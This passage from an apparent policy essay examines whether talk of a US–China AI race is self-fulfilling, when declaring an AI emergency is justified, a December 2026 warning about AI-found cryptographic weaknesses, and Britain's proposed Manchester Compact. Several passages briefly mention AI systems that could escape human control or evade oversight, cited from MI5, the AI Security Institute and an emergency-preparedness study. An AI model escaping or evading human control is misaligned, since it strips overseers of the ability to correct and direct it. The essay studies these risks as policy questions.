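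The result counts slightly against the self-fulfilling view, since reading an argument for outspending China did not make Americans any keener to do so. But everyone in the study, including those who read no further text, had just been told that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compares arguments about how to behave in a race and cannot show what happens when people first hear that there is one. It is more informative about warnings of danger. Reading about catastrophic accidents did not make participants noticeably more eager to race, although they were ordinary citizens with no responsibility for keeping up with China.

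Later experiments cover related questions. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, used original surveys and natural experiments from Britain, Taiwan and Israel, and found that people accept higher economic costs when they see a technology as part of a contest with an adversary. This supports the idea that a sense of rivalry changes what the public will tolerate, but the evidence does not cover the United States or AI policy as a whole. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) concerns how people behave once they are in a race. The LessWrong post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a test in which about half of 42 volunteers imagined a Chinese breakthrough before estimating the chances of cooperation, but the sample is far too small to be conclusive.

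In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, support for developing AI weapons was 39%, but it rose to 53% when Gallup asked people to suppose that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Gallup apparently put both questions to the same people, so some may have changed their answers because the second question invited them to. The result also fits both views equally well, because people would want to match a rival they believed was building weapons, whether or not they were right.

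### Why public opinion is only one link

Polls suggest that race talk does not work mainly by persuading voters. If it did, years of it should have made Americans more hostile to China and more willing to sacrifice safety for speed. But the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of China rose by 19 points between 2023 and 2026, according to Gallup figures in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours a more restrained foreign policy. In an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred stricter rules on AI even if America might lose its lead as a result. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, which reports the survey, does not give the exact share.

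Voters care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated its importance at six or more out of ten. People who knew more about AI rated it higher but were no more worried about China, so they may care as much about the technology itself as about the rival. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 43% called American leadership extremely or very important in June 2026, though the two surveys' questions differ too much to show a decline. Pew also found that 36% thought China was ahead in AI, while 12% thought the United States was. Yet the public still wants stricter rules, so public pressure did not force Washington to race.

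The officials and experts who write policy are a smaller audience than the public and face different pressures. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. Their opinions on China varied, but many saw groupthink, or what they called "hawkflation", and about a quarter had noticed professional pressure. If officials who doubt the race keep quiet in meetings to protect their careers, talk of a race could change policy without changing anyone's mind, and public polls would not detect this effect.

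### What would tell the two views apart

Rivalry between states could cause both the talk of a race and the race itself, just as it could explain both the language and the failures in Sears's cases. To separate the effect of the talk from that of the rivalry, researchers need periods when talk of a race increased while development of the technology slowed, or the reverse.

The months after the September 2026 summit may offer a test, because Trump and Xi spoke of AI in friendlier terms while the models kept improving. If both governments go on adding chips, secrecy and restrictions at the same pace through a long period of mild language, that would support the view that rivalry drives the race and talk only reports it. Washington tightened chip controls three days before the leaders met in November. This is early but weak evidence for that view, because the officials responsible may have believed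 in the race for years. The opposite view would gain support if a loud alarm over a rival that had built nothing new were followed by spending beyond earlier plans. The DeepSeek episode does not qualify, since R1 was a real advance and most of the American measures came before the alarm.

Chinese decisions would be better evidence than American ones. If Beijing began to pool the country's computing power for a single project, internal documents that justified this by quoting American promises of "global dominance" would support Ó hÉigeartaigh. Documents that cited the hacking ability of Claude Mythos would instead suggest that the technology alone had been enough to prompt the decision. Chip controls would be harder to interpret, because they are a real loss to China but also a product of American beliefs about a race.

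Commercial competition should be tested separately, because American laboratories also race each other. If OpenAI and Google respond to a strong Chinese model the same way they respond to an equally strong one from Anthropic, then rivalry between the two governments explains little of the pace of AI development, whether talk of a race causes that rivalry or only reports it. Talk of a race with China might then matter mainly because it helps prevent regulation.

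In a better experiment, researchers could tell one group of congressional staff that China is racing to superintelligence, give a second group an accurate summary of China's AI+ Initiative, and tell a third nothing about China, then ask all three to divide a budget between faster development and safety. A matching study of Chinese officials would be more valuable, though Beijing is unlikely to allow it.

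The most direct test would be for one government to limit its largest training runs in a way the other could verify, which neither has offered to do. If talk of a race is self-fulfilling, the rival should slow down once it sees that nobody is trying to beat it. If the rival instead used the time to catch up and then kept accelerating, talk was not the main cause of the race.

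## Could an AI emergency be declared without speeding up competition?

Even if talk of a race helps to cause one, keeping quiet about a dangerous AI system could do more harm. An alarm can bring attention, money and legal powers sooner than ordinary politics would. AI was not one of Andy Burnham's priorities when he was about to become British prime minister in the summer of 2026, according to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*. On 30 November, a day after the government's AI Security Institute wrote to him about the growing risks, Burnham warned of "a dangerous tipping point" and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The letter can't have been the only reason he acted, because he had been planning since September to seek a global agreement on AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

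An alarm can also widen the range of policies that the public will accept. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that getting one state to act is easier than launching a multilateral effort, so a national alarm may be a step towards a shared one.

### When is an emergency justified?

Ole Wæver would try ordinary politics first, because he saw the resort to security as a sign that politics had failed. His 1995 essay treated the détente of the 1970s as an example of desecuritization. As West Germany became less threatening to the communist governments of Eastern Europe, they had less reason to claim that their survival was at stake, and their critics gained a little more freedom. A government could similarly reassure a rival about its AI programme, which would weaken the rival's alarmists. But détente took years to have this effect, while AI models now improve greatly within months.

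Rita Floyd, a scholar of security ethics, accepts that an emergency can sometimes be right. *The Morality of Security* (2019) borrows from just war theory, which asks when a state may fight. In Floyd's account, securitizing an issue is justified only if:

- the threat to survival is real, whatever people believe about it
- the thing under threat deserves protection, because it serves basic human needs
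- the people declaring the emergency sincerely mean to protect it
- the expected good outweighs the expected harm
- securitization is more likely to work than less harmful options

Floyd sets further conditions for conduct during the emergency, including respect for certain human rights, and for ending it once the threat has gone.

Humanity clearly deserves protection, but experts disagree about how likely AI is to destroy it. Weighing the good and harm of declaring an emergency is even harder, because the harm includes whatever rivals do in response. Suppose two states are 50% likely to race, a race carries an 8% risk of catastrophe, and there is no risk otherwise. The total risk is 4%. Now suppose declaring an emergency leads to precautions that cut the risk of catastrophe in a race to 6%, but also makes a race 80% likely. The total risk rises to 4.8%, even though a race has become less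 dangerous.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer ordinary regulation because threat framing keeps people in a constant state of crisis, while standard, transparent rules are easier for several countries to adopt. They warn that, in an extreme case, a government that sees a rival about to gain an insurmountable lead might attack the rival's data centres. They concede that regulation has to balance long-term planning against the urgency of the technology, and that their approach needs trust between rivals. Routine regulation seems better for dangers that develop slowly. Declaring an emergency is easier to defend when many organisations must act quickly and already know what to do, as they did in December 2026.

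### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Because quantum computers may one day solve some of these problems, the United States has adopted new standards, known as post-quantum cryptography. In *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Segal suggests that many operators of critical systems had delayed switching because it was expensive and disruptive, and because the danger seemed abstract.

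On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use today. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

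| When | Who learned of it | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From summer 2026 | The NSA and the government's AI testing centre | Companies were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, through classified channels | A discovery about algorithms in use was new and valid |
| 2 December | The public | AI companies had made such discoveries, and there was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
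| 5 December | The public | Which two companies had found the weaknesses |

The companies did not publish which algorithms were affected, how they had found the weaknesses or exactly when.

Some exceptional measures came months before the public warning. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". According to the article's text, as posted by interstice (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA also privately "rejected or pulled back" some of the most advanced models. This looks like securitization by the stricter standard adopted at the start, since a security agency was secretly influencing what companies could research and release. The arrangement also seems to have slowed AI down in one area,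 which counts against the idea that emergencies always speed it up. But intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, so the pause may have been meant partly to protect an American advantage. It is too early to know how China will respond.

### What an alarm names, and who raises it

An alarm about a hazard describes a problem that other governments may share, without accusing them as an alarm about a rival would. In the 1990s, for example, engineers warned of the "millennium bug", which would make many computers misread the year 2000. No foreign state was to blame, and at the end of 1999 Russian and American officers sat together at a base in Colorado to make sure that neither side mistook a computer fault for a missile attack. But naming an enemy often attracts more money, as supporters of federal aid for American schools found after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

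The American agencies named no rival state in December, but they did not sound neutral. Their joint statement, published by the NSA, opens with America's long technological lead and calls American leadership "essential to the security of our digital infrastructure". It also credits American models with solving previously unsolved mathematical problems. A Chinese official would therefore have read claims about American capability and leadership before reaching the warning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 5 December Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, promised to ensure "America's leadership" in these technologies. The agencies could have left all this out without making the warning less useful to anyone who had to replace an algorithm.

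The press can also make defensive work look like part of a race. In September China published 119 proposals for new encryption standards and invited researchers worldwide to test them, in order to make its standards safer. A team from universities in Finland and China compiled 556 security findings in two months and credited Chinese AI models with helping to make 63 of them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), a Reuters story, presents those 63 as evidence of China's capabilities. The Shanghai news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) covered the American warning more calmly. Its *美政府：AI最新进展尚未对加密系统构成“即时且广泛的威胁”* (2026) reported the NSA's phrase "significant threat" but put the absence of an immediate threat in the headline.

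A technical body may seem less self-interested than a president, as the WHO does, but it may lack secret information or permission to discuss it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets civilian encryption standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST published only one short statement, which named no algorithms. The NSA was the most useful source, but many cryptographers distrust it, partly because documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that it had secretly weakened standards.

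A technical body's warning can also show rivals what AI can do. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute told Burnham there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. The institute also told him that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. That figure supports the warning that AI is beginning to build AI, but it might also persuade a rival to automate its own laboratories.

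A security service can also warn about a hazard. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, spoke of future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". A member of the House of Lords quoted him in a January 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the quoted passage, he does not blame a foreign state, although much of MI5's work is catching foreign spies.

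### Secrecy and trust

If a government tells a rival about an AI emergency before telling the public, the rival has time to check the claim and prepare without pressure to respond at once. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which the Soviet Union was slow to disclose, governments quickly agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They left reporting voluntary for accidents involving nuclear weapons, which suggests that governments are less willing to share warnings that might reveal something about their military power.

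A rival that receives an early warning may use what it learns. In January 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some Chinese companies about serious flaws in its chips before it told the US government. Security experts worried that Beijing could have learned of the flaws and exploited them. In the case of the cryptographic weaknesses, the American companies told their own government, and Britain heard from its American partner. Neither account mentions an early warning to China, although the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September might have carried one.

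An intelligence agency has another reason to keep such a discovery from a rival. If China replaced a weak algorithm, American codebreakers would lose a chance to read its messages. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". His remark was meant to reassure people about their bank accounts, but it would be less reassuring to a foreign ministry. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decode later, and its own codebreakers could benefit from the same method.

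Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to use them. Nobody without access to classified information can tell. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics itself. If the NSA did keep the weaknesses secret, everyone else lost years in which they could have replaced the algorithms in an orderly way.

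Withholding technical detail makes an attack harder to copy. It may also discourage a race, because earlier models suggest that states compete harder once they know which methods work. But the public then has to judge the danger without evidence. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within weeks. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell to a two-year low, and an American official had to tell people that they did not need to hoard food.

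The secrecy was also incomplete. The NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used in encryption. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

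Similarly, in 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky helped companies secretly prepare a joint repair for a serious flaw he had found in the system that matches internet names to addresses. He then asked other experts not to speculate about the flaw while people installed the repair. The details became public within about two weeks. Even so, the case is a fairly good precedent for partial secrecy, because the repair was available from the day the flaw was announced.

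Anthropic handled another discovery more openly in the same week. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards, after showing the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. These experts soon judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Publication still caused a backlash, but readers could check the mathematics themselves. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the NSA, because publishing an impractical attack is much safer than publishing one that might work.

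A panel of independent experts could examine a secret finding and publish only its severity, the systems affected and the recommended repair. Including people from several countries would give foreign governments more reason to believe the panel, but each new member might leak the finding. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the discovery have promised to keep it secret, so even independent experts cannot currently do this. A partial technical solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that can show a claim is true without revealing why. It could help a company prove that it had broken an algorithm, although naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look.

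### Defensive steps and an end date

An alarm should give people something useful to do, and the December warning did. Eight large technology companies supported the government's call to switch to the new standards sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. Segal calls the coordination between the companies and the government a positive sign and hopes they will repeat it.

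The game described earlier shows why defensive steps should bind all sides. When officials notice only AI's power, each state gains 12 by leading alone and loses 12 by being left behind, so both race. Suppose 8 of the 12 comes from reading the other side's secrets. If both states adopt encryption that AI cannot break, the gain and the loss both fall to 4, and a mutual pause becomes stable again. If only the United States adopts it, China would gain only 4 by leading, but the United States would still gain 12 and so races whatever China does. China would still lose 12 by being left behind, so it races in response.

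Each government has its own reason to replace weak encryption, and the Chinese competition and the American standards are moving both countries in that direction without a treaty. But the change takes years. President Trump's order of June 2026 sets deadlines between 2030 and 2035, and Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems after the warning. Until a rival finishes replacing its encryption, an intelligence agency has a reason to hurry, because it will soon lose the chance to read the rival's secrets. Earlier deadlines would shorten this period, but Soghoian warns that a rushed change could take important systems down.

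The defensive step did not settle whether the companies should keep looking for weaknesses. The administration had asked them to pause, but they argued in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. They are right that attackers could find flaws that have always existed, and that finding them early gives defenders time. But they also have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, and their argument could justify research into almost any dangerous ability. It is most convincing when a repair is ready, and less convincing for a danger such as loss of control, which has no known repair.

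Alaga and Schuett proposed a broader arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. Work would resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. Such a pause would respond to a specific hazard, bind competitors and have a defined end. But every competitor would also learn that the dangerous capability was achievable, and competition law might forbid this coordination. A developer outside the agreement could use the pause to catch up.

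Other proposals focus on one government. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons, or a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights. The theft could easily lead to competition between states. A government preparing for all three should probably keep the plans separate, so that its response to an escaped system does not depend on officials whose main job is to defeat a rival.

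An end date forces officials to justify keeping their emergency powers. The WHO's temporary recommendations, for example, expire after three months unless the director-general extends them. But renewal can become routine. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it, and presidents have renewed one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Tying the end to a completed task may work better. The emergency over encryption could end when the important systems have adopted the new standards. An emergency over AI that escapes control has no such endpoint, which is a good reason to turn the measures it requires into ordinary law as soon as possible.

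### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's proposal in November 2026 came close to an alarm of this kind. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
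2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham named a hazard, AI that improves itself without human direction, and published the advice he relied on from a technical institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". His language was urgent, but he mostly asked for a cabinet committee, tests, standards and a cybersecurity bill, which are all part of normal politics. The £500 million his government cited for testing AI and improving public defences was already in the Budget. None of this gives another country much reason to speed up its AI development.

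The compact is weaker on what states would have to do. It doesn't set an agreed trigger for an alarm, penalize states for concealing an incident or limit the pace of development. A government that believed its own engineers were in control could sign it and keep racing. Washington might also use the phrase "bad actors" in the fourth guardrail to defend restrictions on China. The AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may be more precise.

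Britain presents itself as an "honest broker", but Beijing may have doubts about a country that learned of the cryptographic discovery through classified American channels. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which might help if the offer includes China. He also wants an international agreement before he introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That could prevent conflicting rules, but it means Britain is asking other governments to accept safeguards it has not yet imposed on its own developers.
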